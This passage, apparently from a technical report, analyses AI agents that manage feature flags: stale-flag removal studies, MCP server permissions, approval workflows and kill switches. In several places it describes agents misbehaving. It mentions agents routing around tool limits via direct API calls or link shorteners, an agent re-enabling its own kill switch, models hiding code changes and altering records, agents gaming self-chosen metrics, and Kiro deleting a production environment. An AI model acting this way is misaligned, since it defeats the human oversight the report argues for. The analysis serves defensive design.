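The DoorDash study observed no bugs or regressions from any of the 50 changes, and concludes that its agents may leave a removal incomplete but do not make it incorrect. A sample of 50 is too small to support such a broad conclusion. Let *p* be the true chance that a removal causes a regression. To find the largest *p* that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none in 50 independent removals:

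```text
(1 − p)^50 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058
```

The result is therefore compatible with a regression rate of up to about 6%. At that rate, removing all 1,659 stale flags would cause about 96 regressions. At a true rate of 1%, removing them all would cause about 17 regressions, but a sample of 50 would still contain none about 60% of the time. Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 removals in a row without a regression, and DoorDash has enough stale flags to run that test.

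The calculation also assumes that the engineers would have noticed any regression. The study doesn't report how long they watched the changed services, and a fault in a monthly billing job could take weeks to appear. Nineteen of the 50 changes also needed a revision or an engineer's help, so the record partly reflects human review. For the 31 that engineers accepted immediately, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 9%.

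The 90% success rate is also uncertain. With 45 successes in 50 attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%, and it accounts only for chance variation in the sample. Chandratre and Datar, who wrote the study, work at DoorDash and built the system. They also classified the outcomes and assigned the difficulty levels after the work was done, although the engineers who reviewed the changes helped decide which ones counted as successes.

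The 50 flags were the latest removals, not a random sample of stale flags. An engineer had already approved the value for each one, so the sample probably excluded flags that were too ambiguous to approve. All 50 came from one company's Kotlin code, and the agents attempted each flag only once, though a second attempt might have gone differently. Unleash's *Tired of Cleaning Up Stale Feature Flags?* describes two runs of the same prompt with the same model, one of which gave a perfect result and the other an unjustified 1,000-line change.

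The study also doesn't show that agents did better than rules would have. It argues that Piranha can't follow DoorDash's wrapper functions, but it doesn't report trying Piranha on the same flags. Forty-one of the 50 were on/off flags, the kind Piranha handles best. Engineers accepted 62% of the agents' changes without revision, compared with 65% of Piranha's at Uber. The two companies' code is too different for these rates to show which method is better, but they give no reason to discard rules where they work. PolyglotPiranha took an average of about ten seconds per flag in a test on 24 flags, and its rules don't vary from one run to the next. A team whose code reads flags directly could use rules first and give agents the flags that the rules can't fully remove.

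### Results from other companies

Other companies have described similar agents but published less about how well they work. The DoorDash study reviewed reports from six companies, including Google and Duolingo, and found no success rates in them.

*How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) gives the most useful account of removing flags from tests. Google already had a rule-based tool for C++, but it missed some cases, and Google wanted a method that worked in any language. Tests often use a stand-in for the real flag with a slightly different name, so a search for the flag doesn't find it. Google's engineers have a Gemini model mark the matching stand-ins with comments, which guide a second step that deletes the code. Some tests cover several flags at once, and even a person finds it hard to decide which parts to keep. If one of these tests fails, the model tries to repair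 it or leaves it to a reviewer.

When Google used AI to move old tests to a newer testing library, engineers committed about 87% of the AI-written code unchanged. Google gives no such figure for removing flags. Review speed was the bottleneck in the test migration too, so Google limited the number of changes it generated each week.

The other reports mainly show that companies are using the method. Duolingo built a flag remover on OpenAI's Codex CLI and had it running in about a week. At the time of its report, the tool opened pull requests "with no real validation", and the company was still working on running tests first. Hagoel (2026), in *How We Used AI to Clean Up 200+ Feature Flags*, describes an open-source tool from the software company Relevance AI. It looks for flags that have stayed at 0% or 100% for 30 days and opens draft pull requests to remove them. Hagoel doesn't say how many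 of those drafts needed repairs. OpenAI's *Building an AI-native engineering team* lists flag clean-up among the routine tasks the company gives to Codex, but gives no results.

### Kill switches that look stale

An agent can remove a flag correctly and still do harm if the flag was a kill switch. DoorDash considers a flag stale if nobody has changed it for 90 days, the code still refers to it, nobody has archived or retired it, and it is not on an exclusion list. A good kill switch may go unchanged for years while programs keep checking it, so under these criteria only the exclusion list distinguishes it from an abandoned release flag.

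Rules based on how programs use a flag have the same weakness. CloudBees' *Understanding flag impressions and activity status* defines a flag as stale if programs have read it during the chosen period and always received the same value, so an idle kill switch counts as stale.

Suppose an agent mistakes `killswitch.new-pricing` for a stale flag and keeps its current value, "off". It deletes the if-statement that could return customers to `old_pricing`, which leaves:

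```python
def price(cart):
    return new_pricing(cart)
```

Suppose an agent mistakes a kill switch for a stale flag and removes it from the pricing code. Customers see no difference and the tests pass. If the agent changes only the code, the switch may remain in the flag service. The team discovers the mistake months later, when the pricing code fails and flipping the switch does nothing. A study that counts regressions in the weeks after a removal would record this removal as a success.

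Uber's experience suggests that flags still in use are often mistaken for stale ones. Reviewers closed 182 of the 1,727 PolyglotPiranha pull requests they had acted on, about a tenth, because the flag was still in use in an unfinished experiment. Barik and colleagues say that Uber also keeps some flags as kill switches after a full rollout, and that flag authors can reject a removal and mark the flag as not stale. This protection depends on the author remembering what the flag is for, or on a new owner finding out.

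Recording a flag's type when someone creates it is more reliable. LaunchDarkly's *Flag lifecycle management* classes kill switches as permanent, and LaunchDarkly checks only temporary flags for staleness. Unleash's *Feature Flag Types* gives kill switches no end date, but a 2024 version of its list gave "operational" flags an expected lifetime of only seven days. Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues count kill switches as operational flags, so if a team followed their classification and chose that type, Unleash could have marked a kill switch as potentially stale after a week. Customers can change these lifetimes and should check them before letting a stale marking trigger an agent, because Unleash can start an automatic removal when someone marks a flag as stale.

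A flag's type can also go out of date. If a team keeps `new-search` as a kill switch after the rollout, someone has to change its type from release to kill switch, or it will still look like a leftover flag.

CloudBees stops tracking how programs use a flag once it is marked permanent, so nobody gets a warning when the feature behind it disappears and the flag actually becomes stale. A team can find these flags by reviewing its permanent flags once or twice a year and flipping each one in a test environment. If flipping a flag changes nothing, either the flag is broken or the team no longer needs it.

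DoorDash may soon rely more heavily on its exclusion list, because Chandratre and Datar plan to let the system skip the engineer's confirmation in low-risk cases. One example is an on/off flag at 100% whose fallback value already matches production, which leaves little doubt about which value to keep. But some kill switches also fit this description, because they are ordinary flags that stay on for everyone and fall back to "on" if the flag service fails. The flag's owner would still review the pull request, but only after an agent had removed the switch and every check had passed. A safer rule would skip the confirmation only for flags that their owners have marked as temporary.

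## What can agents do to production flags with the tools on offer?

Most of the official tools let an AI agent turn production flags on and off if its account has permission. Unleash and LaunchDarkly can hold such a change until a person approves it, but only if the customer has set production to require approval. Some other limits are only instructions, which an agent might not follow.

### Five MCP servers compared

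Each tool on an MCP server has a description and inputs for the agent to fill in. To turn off the flag `new-search`, for example, an agent supplies the flag's name, the new state and the environment, such as staging or production. Each environment has its own flag states.

The makers differ most on what agents can do in production. One of the sample requests in ConfigCat's *MCP Server* turns a flag on in all environments at once. According to Datadog's *Feature Flags MCP Server*, the tool for changing a flag's state cannot modify production. The table uses the makers' own undated documentation.

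| Server | Create | Turn on or off in production | Approve a change | Archive | Delete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unleash (version 2) | Yes, switched off | Yes, or files a change request if the environment requires one | No | Yes | No |
| Datadog | Yes | Documentation conflicts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| LaunchDarkly | Yes, switched off | Yes, or files a change request if the environment requires one | No, but can apply an approved change | Yes | Yes |
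| Optimizely | Yes | Yes, by updating the flag | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
| ConfigCat | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |

An action that is "not mentioned" may still be possible. Datadog's own reference omits a tool for archiving flags that appears in a list from another company, Composio's *Datadog MCP server for AI agents and assistants*.

Datadog's product page rules out using its update tool in production, but a sample request in its tool reference uses the tool to roll out a flag to 50% of users in production. The reference also includes a sample production request for a tool that replaces all the rules deciding which users get which version of a feature. One of the pages may be out of date. A customer who relies on the limit should test it on a harmless production flag.

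Unleash offers a few tools, each of which handles a complete task. One of its sample requests is "Turn off payments in production." If production requires change requests, the server files one and gives the agent a link to pass on. A person then has to approve and apply it. If the engineer whose account the agent uses already has an unfinished change request, Unleash adds the agent's change to it, and the server submits everything, including the engineer's unfinished changes.

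Unleash's server also creates a kill switch if the one requested doesn't exist. An agent that gets the name wrong during an incident could therefore create a switch that no program reads, and report that payments are off while customers are still paying. Names like `disable-payments` add to the risk, because the agent has to turn the switch on to stop payments. Unleash says agents usually look up the names they need first.

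### How LaunchDarkly's tools work with approvals

If production requires approval, turning off a flag through LaunchDarkly's server takes five steps:

1. The agent asks the `toggle-flag` tool to turn off `new-search` in production.
2. LaunchDarkly leaves the flag on and replies that the change needs approval, with a copy of the attempted instructions.
3. The agent sends those instructions to `create-approval-request`.
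4. A human reviewer approves the request.
5. The agent calls `apply-approval-request`, and the flag turns off.

Unleash leaves the last step, applying the change, to a person. With LaunchDarkly, a reviewer has to approve the change, but the agent can choose when to apply it. If the reviewer approves it on Friday afternoon, the agent could apply it on Saturday, when fewer people are watching.

LaunchDarkly describes this procedure for flipping flags and changing rollouts, but not in its descriptions of the tools for archiving and deleting flags. It also doesn't mention approval for its automated rollout tool, which by default turns a flag on without a gradual rollout as soon as running programs start to read it. LaunchDarkly may still enforce approval in these cases, so a team should test each one.

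An agent can also change a flag's label from permanent to temporary. LaunchDarkly checks only temporary flags for staleness, so a mistaken change could put a kill switch on the list for removal.

### Four places to put a limit

A request passes through several programs before a flag changes. The model reads the tool's description and writes the request. The client, the program the agent runs in, may ask the user to allow the request. The MCP server passes the request to the flag service with an access token, a key that identifies an account. The flag service checks what that account may do and whether the environment requires approval.

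| Where the limit sits | Example | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tool's description | An instruction to delete a flag only after a safety check | The model following the instruction |
| A prompt in the user's client | A "Run tool" button | The client showing the prompt and the user reading it |
| The flag service's rules | Production requires a change request | The customer turning on the rule and giving the agent no way to override it |
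| The token's permissions | An account that can read flags but not change them | The agent having no other token |

A limit in a tool's description is an instruction to the model, like any other, and models don't always follow instructions. In Uppala's experiment, described earlier, models sometimes chose tools that their prompt had forbidden. LaunchDarkly tells agents always to run its safety check before deleting a flag, and to delete only if the result is "safe". Optimizely says that the agent "always confirms" the project, environment and details before it changes anything. But customers can connect any AI client that supports remote MCP servers, and Optimizely doesn't explain what would make every agent do this.

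A prompt in the client involves a person only if that person sees it. ConfigCat says only that users "typically" have to click "Run tool". Unleash found that one coding agent, OpenCode, automatically accepted a consent prompt without showing it to the user. That prompt only asked permission to send feedback to Unleash, but a client that handled prompts for flag changes the same way would remove the human check. Unleash no longer sends OpenCode this prompt and keeps feedback off until the user changes a setting.

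LaunchDarkly labels its tools for archiving and deleting flags "destructive", but not `toggle-flag`. A client that showed prompts only for tools labeled destructive would prompt the user before an agent archived an unused flag, but would let the agent switch off the flag that controls payments without a prompt.

The flag service's rules are firmer because they don't depend on the model or the client, but they have exceptions. Datadog's *Permissions and Access Control for Feature Flags* lists a permission that lets an account override the approval process or disable approvals on existing flags. An agent's account should not have this permission if the team relies on approvals.

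A maker can also leave a tool out, as Unleash does with deletion. This is stronger than an instruction, because a model can't call a tool that the server doesn't have. LaunchDarkly customers can do something similar by adding settings to the server's address that limit which tools the client sees. In both cases, though, the account behind the token may still have permission for the missing operation.

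### Why a "confirm" value is not human approval

LaunchDarkly's `delete-flag` tool runs only if the request contains `confirm=true`. Simplified, a request to delete a kill switch looks like this:

```json
{
  "tool": "delete-flag",
  "flagKey": "killswitch.new-pricing",
  "confirm": true
}
```

The model writes the whole deletion request, including the `true` on the last line. If it has mistaken the kill switch for a stale flag, its reason for requesting the deletion is also a reason to write `true`. Requiring the extra value can stop an incomplete request and may prompt the model to check the flag again, but the value doesn't show whether anyone was asked.

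Datadog uses both this method and a stronger one for tools outside its flag service. The weaker method protects the tools that change what Bits, Datadog's own AI agent, may do without approval. These tools require `confirm: true`, and Datadog says the user's agent "should check with you before setting it". An agent that set it without checking could loosen the limits on Bits.

Datadog's governance tools, which can revoke unused access keys, instead return a description of the exact change. The client shows it to the user, and the tool acts only after the user approves the change. If any value in the request changes, Datadog requires new approval, so an agent can't get approval to revoke one key and then revoke another. This still depends on the client showing the description to a person. A change request doesn't, if the reviewer has to log in to the flag service with an account that the agent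 can't use.

### Why the token needs the same limit

Many coding agents can run commands as well as call MCP tools, so they may be able to contact a flag service directly. Aprovan Labs' *Enable a feature flag in an environment* reproduces a command from Datadog's programming interface that turns on a flag in whichever environment the caller names:

```text
POST /feature-flags/{flag}/environments/{environment}/enable
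```

Even if Datadog's MCP tool does refuse to change production, an agent whose key allows this command could still run it to turn on a production flag. It could do so without malice, since a coding agent whose tool call fails may look for another way to finish the task, as some did in the experiments described earlier.

When developers run Unleash's MCP server on their own machines, the usual setup puts a personal access token in the AI client's settings, where an agent may easily find it. The token has all the permissions of the engineer who owns it. Unleash leaves deletion out of the MCP server because nobody can undo it, but if the engineer is allowed to delete flags, an agent that reads the token could delete them through Unleash's API.

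A separate account for the agent closes this gap if its permissions match the limits on the tools. ConfigCat suggests creating a dedicated user with only the necessary permissions, such as read-only access. This matters more with ConfigCat because its MCP server can delete flags and manage members and their permissions. One sample request invites someone as an administrator. An agent using an administrator's account might therefore be able to remove its own limits.

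Permissions can also be too broad. According to Datadog's tool reference, creating a flag and updating it in an environment require the same write permission, so this permission alone can't allow one without the other. Datadog customers can also give service accounts, the accounts that programs use, access levels for individual flags. A "Contributor" can suggest changes to a flag but can't approve them, while an "Editor" can do both, so Contributor is the closer match for an agent that should only propose changes.

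The team can check the match by using the agent's token to attempt a forbidden change directly, without the MCP server, on a flag that no program reads. If the change succeeds, the limit exists only in the tool. The team should also know how to withdraw access. Tokens from Unleash's browser login expire after 24 hours. ConfigCat's client connections renew themselves until they go unused for 14 days, but a change to the account's permissions takes effect immediately.

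### LaunchDarkly and the AWS DevOps Agent

The AWS DevOps Agent investigates faults in running software. According to an account of its general release quoted by InfoQ (2026), it starts work when an alarm goes off, without waiting for a person to ask. Customers can connect it to LaunchDarkly's MCP server so that it can include flags in its search for the cause.

In the process AWS describes, the agent finds recent deployments of the failing service, looks up the associated flags and checks their states. If a relevant flag is on, the agent recommends turning it off before it suggests a full rollback. An engineer reviews the recommendation and makes the change in LaunchDarkly.

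In AWS's example, a service produced 136 errors in ten minutes. The agent traced them to a flag that set how long the service waited for replies from other systems. Someone had changed it from 2,000 milliseconds to 30, which was too short for the service's database calls. The agent recommended going back to the old value and wrote a plan to record the error rate, restore the setting and check that the errors stopped. The engineer changed the flag, and the error rate returned to normal within minutes.

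This is a favourable case, because the flag change caused the fault and LaunchDarkly keeps a record of such changes. The cause would be harder to find if the flag had been on for weeks and new data had exposed a fault in the code behind it. If a team had changed several flags that morning, the agent could pick the wrong one. AWS gives no figures for how often its recommendations are right.

LaunchDarkly claims that a flag can contain a fault "in milliseconds". That is plausible for delivering the change to a server with a streaming connection, but not for the whole response. In Google's outage of May 2025, most of the response time was spent on diagnosis. An agent that found the right flag quickly could save far more time than faster delivery would, but neither company has published a measurement of this. AWS says more cautiously that turning off a flag can be faster than a rollback "in some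 scenarios".

LaunchDarkly also advertises the connection as free of "an approval chain that breaks the agent's momentum", but its tools can require approval, and in AWS's example a person makes the change.

The same AWS agent can review code before a deployment. AWS's sample instructions tell it to always recommend a flag for certain changes, such as those to payments, logins or database structure. The recommendation includes a rollout plan and describes what will happen when the flag is off, including any effects on data. The developer can add the flag or record a reason for going ahead without one. This could help a team decide which parts of an agent's change need a kill switch when nobody has read all the code, although AWS doesn't report how many risky changes the review misses.

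AWS's agent leaves the flag change to an engineer, but the LaunchDarkly server it connects to also has tools for flipping and deleting flags. AWS tells customers to use a LaunchDarkly key "with appropriate scopes" but doesn't specify which scopes. A key that can only read flags would be enough for the incident example, because the engineer makes the change. The choice of key matters because customers register the server once per AWS account, and all of the account's Agent Spaces, the separate workspaces in which the agent runs, share it.

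## Should agents be allowed to create, flip or delete flags in production?

An agent can safely create flags that start switched off. There is also a good case for letting it flip a short list of tested switches without approval during an incident. Releasing new behaviour to customers and deleting flags should need a person's approval. Whether a flip is "on" or "off" is a poor guide to its risk, because turning off a flag can disable a protection as easily as a faulty feature.

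### Four positions

Cloudflare's *Introducing Flagship* (2026), the announcement of the company's own flag service, proposes letting agents run the whole release loop. An agent deploys code behind a flag that is off, then turns the flag on for itself or a small group and watches the results. It widens the rollout if the results are good and turns the flag off if they aren't. People set the boundaries but aren't involved in every step.

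The best argument for letting agents change flags in production is that they can learn things from real users that they can't learn from tests. ZenML's *Feature Flags as LLMOps Infrastructure for Agentic Development Teams* (2026) summarises a discussion between two people who build tools for agents. An agent can check that a page's buttons work, but it can't reliably judge whether people will like the page. If it shows three designs to real users and the purchase rates are 3%, 7% and 5%, it can act on the result. With hundreds of agents submitting changes, a person who had to approve every step would soon delay them all.

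An older argument about human developers supports the same conclusion. Nadel argues in *If You Trust Your Developers To Deploy Code* that a company that trusts its developers to deploy code should also trust them to flip flags. A company could apply the same reasoning to agents it allows to deploy.

A more cautious position is that agents should only recommend flag changes and leave people to make them. LaunchDarkly takes this position on its connection to the AWS DevOps Agent, which could speed up diagnosis without giving the agent any power over production. In *Modernizing Incident Response with LLMs, RAG and the MCP*, Amazon engineer Papapanagiotou proposes that agents have read-only access by default and that any change require a preview, a reason, a link to a ticket and a person's confirmation. The drawback is that someone has to be awake to respond, and LaunchDarkly itself calls an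 agent that can find a problem but not act on it "at best, a sophisticated pager".

A third rule would let agents turn flags off but not on. Turning a flag off by mistake is usually safer because it returns users to behaviour that recently worked, instead of exposing them to something new. No flag company appears to recommend exactly this rule for AI agents, but the automatic shut-off described earlier already follows it without an agent. An agent would help with faults that nobody had set a limit for, but those are also the cases where people can least predict what it will do.

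Finally, a team can bar agents from writing to production flags. This is the easiest rule to enforce, because a read-only account, which ConfigCat suggests as one option, can't change a flag even if the model reasons badly or someone deceives it. But a coding agent that can merge code can still change what users see by editing the flag's if-statement or fallback value, so the ban only works alongside code review.

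Cloudflare is mainly discussing new features and LaunchDarkly is mainly discussing outages, so these positions conflict less than they seem to. A team can adopt a different position for each operation.

### What can go wrong with each operation

Creating a flag that is off by default changes nothing for users. The agent may duplicate an existing flag or fail to list an owner, and probably nobody will notice until a clean-up or an incident, but archiving the flag undoes the mistake. Østhus, Unleash's chief executive, says in *Without feature flags, your AI software will break you* (2026) that Unleash can assess every pull request and automatically create a flag when the risk is high. This is a sensible job for an agent because people forget to create flags.

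Unleash lets an agent make one flag depend on another, which is riskier than it looks. If `new-checkout` is on for everyone and an agent makes it depend on `payments-v2`, which is off, the new checkout disappears even though nobody turned off its flag. Permission to create flags should therefore not include permission to link existing ones.

Turning on a flag can do the most immediate damage. The new code may charge customers, send emails or write data that the old code can't read, and turning the flag off only prevents further harm. Monitoring catches crashes quickly, but a wrong calculation may go unnoticed until a customer spots it. If a database change prevents users from moving back to the old version, ZenML regards the rollout as a one-way migration, not an experiment. A person should decide when to start that kind of migration.

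The same discussion suggests limiting exposure by time as well as by share of users, for example by showing a feature to everyone for a few seconds or minutes. Servers that poll once a minute would mostly miss a change that lasted a few seconds. With longer periods, a severe fault would affect every customer who used the product before the feature was turned off. In the earlier example, collecting the 2,300 requests needed to detect a doubled failure rate would take nearly 14 minutes at full exposure.

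An agent asked to release a feature can accidentally remove it from users who already have it. Unleash's server replaces the existing rollout targets with the final state the agent describes. If beta testers already have `new-checkout` and someone asks for a rollout to 10% of users, an agent that omits the testers will remove the feature from most of them.

Turning off a flag by mistake is often easy to notice and reverse, because users complain about the missing feature and someone turns the flag back on. The exceptions are serious and are covered separately below.

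There is little reason to let an unsupervised agent delete flags. Deleting them quickly has no benefit, and the mistakes described earlier are slow to surface and sometimes permanent. DoorDash's removal process is largely automated, but it still requires an engineer's confirmation before a flag is removed.

### Is turning off a flag always safe?

Suppose a shop's checkout slows down because the company that supplies its fraud scores is responding slowly. An agent investigating the delay finds a flag called `fraud-check` and turns it off. Every metric the agent can see improves. Checkout speeds up, errors fall, and sales rise because the shop no longer rejects suspicious orders. Weeks later, after the goods have shipped, the shop discovers the mistake when cardholders dispute the charges.

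The shop's managers might have flipped the same flag, because a day of extra fraud can cost less than a day without sales. But that is a decision about how much fraud to accept, and an agent told to fix a slow page has no authority to make it.

Turning off logging causes a similar problem. An agent could turn off `audit-log` to relieve an overloaded database, and customers would see no difference. Turning it back on wouldn't recover the records that were never written. If the agent makes another mistake while logging is off, engineers may be unable to work out what it did.

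The "off but not on" rule fails for flags with reversed names, such as `disable-payments`, where turning the flag on stops payments. An agent that may only turn flags off could not stop a payment system that was charging customers twice, but it could restart the system after an engineer had stopped it.

Even an ordinary flag is safe to turn off only if the off path works, as Cloudflare's outage of December 2025 showed.

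Some companies already control both turning flags on and turning them off. GrowthBook 4.4 lets customers require approval for the kill switches that control a flag in each environment. Earlier versions covered only changes to a flag's rules and values. Peter Ho, who heads DevOps at the insurer Prudential, says flipping a flag in production counts as "a change that requires auditing", according to Østhus. Prudential's approvals reach its record-keeping system automatically, so developers don't fill in a separate ticket.

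Requiring approval for every kill switch would slow down the flips that most need to be fast. A better rule is to record a safe state for each flag and let the agent move the flag only towards it:

```python
SAFE_STATE = {
    "new-search": False,              # off: the old search
    "killswitch.new-pricing": True,   # on: the old pricing
    "tool.process_refund": False,     # off: staff pay refunds
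}

def agent_may_flip(flag, new_state):
    return SAFE_STATE.get(flag) == new_state
```

The list omits `fraud-check`, `audit-log` and `disable-payments`, so an agent can't flip them in either direction. The check has to run in the flag service or in a gateway in front of it, and the agent must not be able to edit the list. Someone has to keep the list up to date, because a flag's safe state, like its fallback value, can change as the feature matures.

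### When does it pay to act without approval?

Suppose a fault costs *D* dollars a minute and approval takes *T* minutes. If the agent has chosen the right flip, waiting costs *D* × *T*. If it has chosen the wrong one, acting immediately costs *W*, which a reviewer would have prevented. Let *p* be the chance that the flip is wrong. On average, acting without approval pays when:

```text
p × W  <  (1 − p) × D × T

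With p = 0.1, D = $2,000 and T = 12 minutes:
W  <  0.9 × $2,000 × 12 / 0.1  =  $216,000
```

The numbers are invented, but changing them shows what matters:

| Situation | *p* | *D* | *T* | Acting pays if *W* is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The example above | 10% | $2,000 | 12 minutes | $216,000 |
| The cause is less clear | 30% | $2,000 | 12 minutes | $56,000 |
| An engineer is already at the screen | 10% | $2,000 | 2 minutes | $36,000 |
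| The fault is mild | 10% | $50 | 12 minutes | $5,400 |
| Nothing is wrong | 10% | $0 | 12 minutes | $0 |

The last row covers deletion and routine maintenance. If waiting does no harm, any chance of a harmful mistake is a reason to wait. Cutting the wait for a reviewer from 12 minutes to 2 also makes a large difference, so a team that can reach its reviewers faster has less need to let agents act alone.

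The cost *W* depends heavily on how soon someone notices the mistake. A wrong flip that stops checkout might cost the shop $5,000 a minute, but if an alarm leads someone to reverse it in ten minutes, *W* is $50,000 and acting is worth the risk. Wrongly turning off the fraud check might cost only $100 a minute, but if nobody notices for 30 days, *W* is about $4.3 million. An agent that compared only the costs per minute would get both decisions wrong.

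The weakest part of the calculation is *p*. To estimate it, a team needs a record of how often the agent is right, not just the agent's stated confidence. The team could start by having the agent only recommend flips, and compare each recommendation with what the engineers later found. It would take 29 correct recommendations in a row to show with 95% confidence that *p* is below 10%. A team with two suitable incidents a month would need more than a year to collect them, and changing the model during that time would weaken the evidence.

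The formula also assumes a perfect reviewer. If reviewers catch only half of the wrong flips, waiting prevents half as much harm, and the limit in the first example doubles to $432,000. A tired engineer who approves whatever the agent proposes adds a 12-minute delay but little protection. But reviewers sometimes have information that the agent can't see, for instance that a big customer is in the middle of a demonstration.

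An average can hide a loss that the company could not survive, as Knight Capital's experience suggests. Treating each flip separately is also misleading if twenty agents run the same model and all react to the same false alarm, because each flip may fall below the limit while the total is far above it.

*p* can also depend on an attacker's actions. Someone who wanted the fraud check off could try to plant misleading text in a log that the agent reads, and would choose a time when turning off the check would do the most harm. Estimates from ordinary incidents don't cover this, so flags that protect against deliberate attacks should stay off the agent's list even when the formula favours acting.

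A team can avoid much of the trade-off by approving the switch in advance instead of approving each flip. If the engineers have tested `killswitch.new-pricing` and agreed on the conditions for using it, the agent can flip it without waiting. If those conditions can be written as an error limit, an ordinary automatic shut-off is more predictable than an agent.

### An agent that checks its own work

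Many companies don't let the employee who requests a payment approve it, a rule accountants call separation of duties. Cloudflare's release loop lets one agent write the code, turn it on and judge the metrics. If the agent misunderstood the task, it may judge the results by the same misunderstanding. An agent whose code added sales tax twice to every refund would see no errors, and might take the larger refunds as a sign that the code was working.

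The results of a rollout can also be misleading if the agent chooses the metrics. An agent told to raise sales may find that customers buy more when they don't see the delivery charge until the last page, and one told to reduce refunds may make the refund button hard to find. Both changes would look successful if the agent measured only sales or refunds. A person should therefore choose the metrics before the rollout starts and include some that the agent isn't trying to improve, such as complaints or, in the first example, cancelled orders.

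Some evidence, including Cuadron and Gupta's experiment described earlier, suggests that agents judge their own work badly. After security incidents in which Claude acted on the real internet, Anthropic identified two recurring problems. Claude's reasoning was biased, in that it tended to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real, and it was recklessly willing to do harm in pursuit of its task. Those tasks were very different from watching an error graph, but an agent intent on finishing a rollout could similarly dismiss a rise in errors as noise.

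A second agent can do some of the checking. LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor* describes how one of its teams uses three agents to handle alerts. The first investigates and writes a plan. The second rechecks the evidence and can rewrite or reject the plan. The third makes the change and opens a pull request, which the on-call engineer reviews. This system repairs code and does not flip flags, but a team could divide a rollout the same way.

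A second agent helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If each misses one bad plan in ten and their mistakes are independent, together they miss one in a hundred. If they run the same model and read the same logs, they may miss mostly the same plans, and together could still miss nearly one in ten. LaunchDarkly's final human review guards against these shared mistakes.

Flags can also let code reach users without a careful review. A reviewer may look less closely at code behind a flag that is off, because merging it changes nothing for users. A colleague who is asked weeks later to raise the flag from 0% to 10% of customers may then assume that the reviewer checked the code properly. The change request should therefore link to the pull requests for the code behind the flag and name their reviewers. Nadel's comparison with deployment fails if agents can merge code without review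 while its flag is off, because the flip is then the last chance for anyone to read the code before it affects users.

Code can also go live without a flag flip. If a flag is already on for everyone, any code an agent adds inside the flag's if-statement reaches customers at the next deployment, and there is no change in the flag service to approve. An earlier approval covered only the code that existed at the time. Teams should review additions behind an active flag as carefully as code with no flag.

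### The Kiro outage at AWS

The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports that in mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, change a system that customers use to examine their costs. According to four people familiar with the matter, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was interrupted for 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them. The engineers had not asked for a second person's approval, which was normally required.

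Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. The newspaper had also reported a second outage involving an AI tool, and Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

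In its reply, Amazon does not deny that Kiro made the change, and it calls the interruption brief without saying how long it lasted. The two sides mainly disagree about whether to blame the agent or its permissions, but they agree that the access was too broad, which matters more to a team deciding what to allow. Amazon had told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Such a default can fail without any change to the agent, because it depends on the engineer's permissions.

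Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which restores the second check. In LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026), Kashif Nazir, an architect at the software company Cloudhouse, similarly worried less about insecure AI-written code than about permissions "no one properly thought through".

No report of the outage mentions a feature flag, so the outage is evidence about permissions, not flags. It also suggests why deletion needs tighter control than other operations, since turning off a flag would not have restored an environment the agent had deleted.

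### Why an agent must not control its own kill switch

A team uses an agent's kill switch when it no longer trusts the agent's judgement. If the agent can flip the switch, the team still depends on that judgement to stop the agent.

An agent that can flip flags could undo a kill switch just to finish its task, without any wish to survive. Suppose a customer asks a support agent with this permission for a refund, and the refund tool returns a message that it is switched off. An agent trained to finish tasks may look for the reason, find the flag `tool.process_refund` and turn it back on, as it might repair any other fault.

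Anthropic's October 2026 report describes unintended actions of this kind. Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the behaviour much less severe than its earlier security incidents. None of the report's four categories of behaviour involves a kill switch, but the link-shortening case resembles the refund example because the model found a route that the tool's limit did not cover.

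Giving the switch to another agent helps only partly. In case studies from its alignment research, Anthropic describes models that acted against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model. The failures included hiding a code change and altering records. Anthropic also reports substantial progress against some of the misbehaviour it found earlier. The cases are deliberately difficult and don't show how often a working agent would do such things, but they are a reason for a person to hold a switch that works without any agent's cooperation.

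An agent can disable its kill switch without flipping it if it can change its own permissions, approve change requests or edit the code that reads the switch. A coding agent might disable the switch by accident if it mistakes it for a stale flag while cleaning up its own code. The team should keep the check that stops the agent in a repository or gateway that the agent can't change.

An agent can be allowed to use its own kill switch, but only to stop itself. If it notices that it is repeating the same failed action, it should be able to halt and call for help, but only a person should be able to restart it.

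### Permissions by operation and risk

Each agent needs its own account. Unleash observes that an agent acting for a user inherits the user's permissions but not the user's intent, context or accountability. In Papapanagiotou's design at Amazon, people and agents use the same tools, but the agent's program and the person's session have separate roles, so an engineer can withdraw the agent's access without locking out a colleague. Unleash, which sells a product for this problem, cites a 2026 survey of 235 security leaders at large companies in which 92% could not identify the AI agents running in their systems. A company that doesn't know which agents it has can hardly set permissions for them.

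An agent's write access to production flags should expire. When an alarm starts an incident, the flag service could let the agent flip three listed switches for one hour, then withdraw the permission automatically. People often forget to revoke permissions they granted in a hurry, and an expiry time removes those permissions anyway.

A rate limit caps the damage from a confused agent. Without one, an agent could turn off a feature, see the errors stop, conclude that it had fixed the fault, turn the feature back on, and repeat this all night. Limiting agents to two flips per incident, with no permission to turn anything back on, would prevent this. The limit has to cover all agents together, because ten agents with two flips each could still change twenty flags. If the incident needs a third flip, a person should take over.

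The log should record more than the time and the new state. Unleash recommends tying each change to the agent that made it, the approval it followed and the metric that triggered it. Someone should also read the log promptly. According to a White House statement quoted in IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Anthropic discovered past incidents only in late September, and the activity had stopped by the time the company reported them. Alerting the on-call engineer whenever an agent flips a flag would reveal a mistake much sooner than a monthly review.

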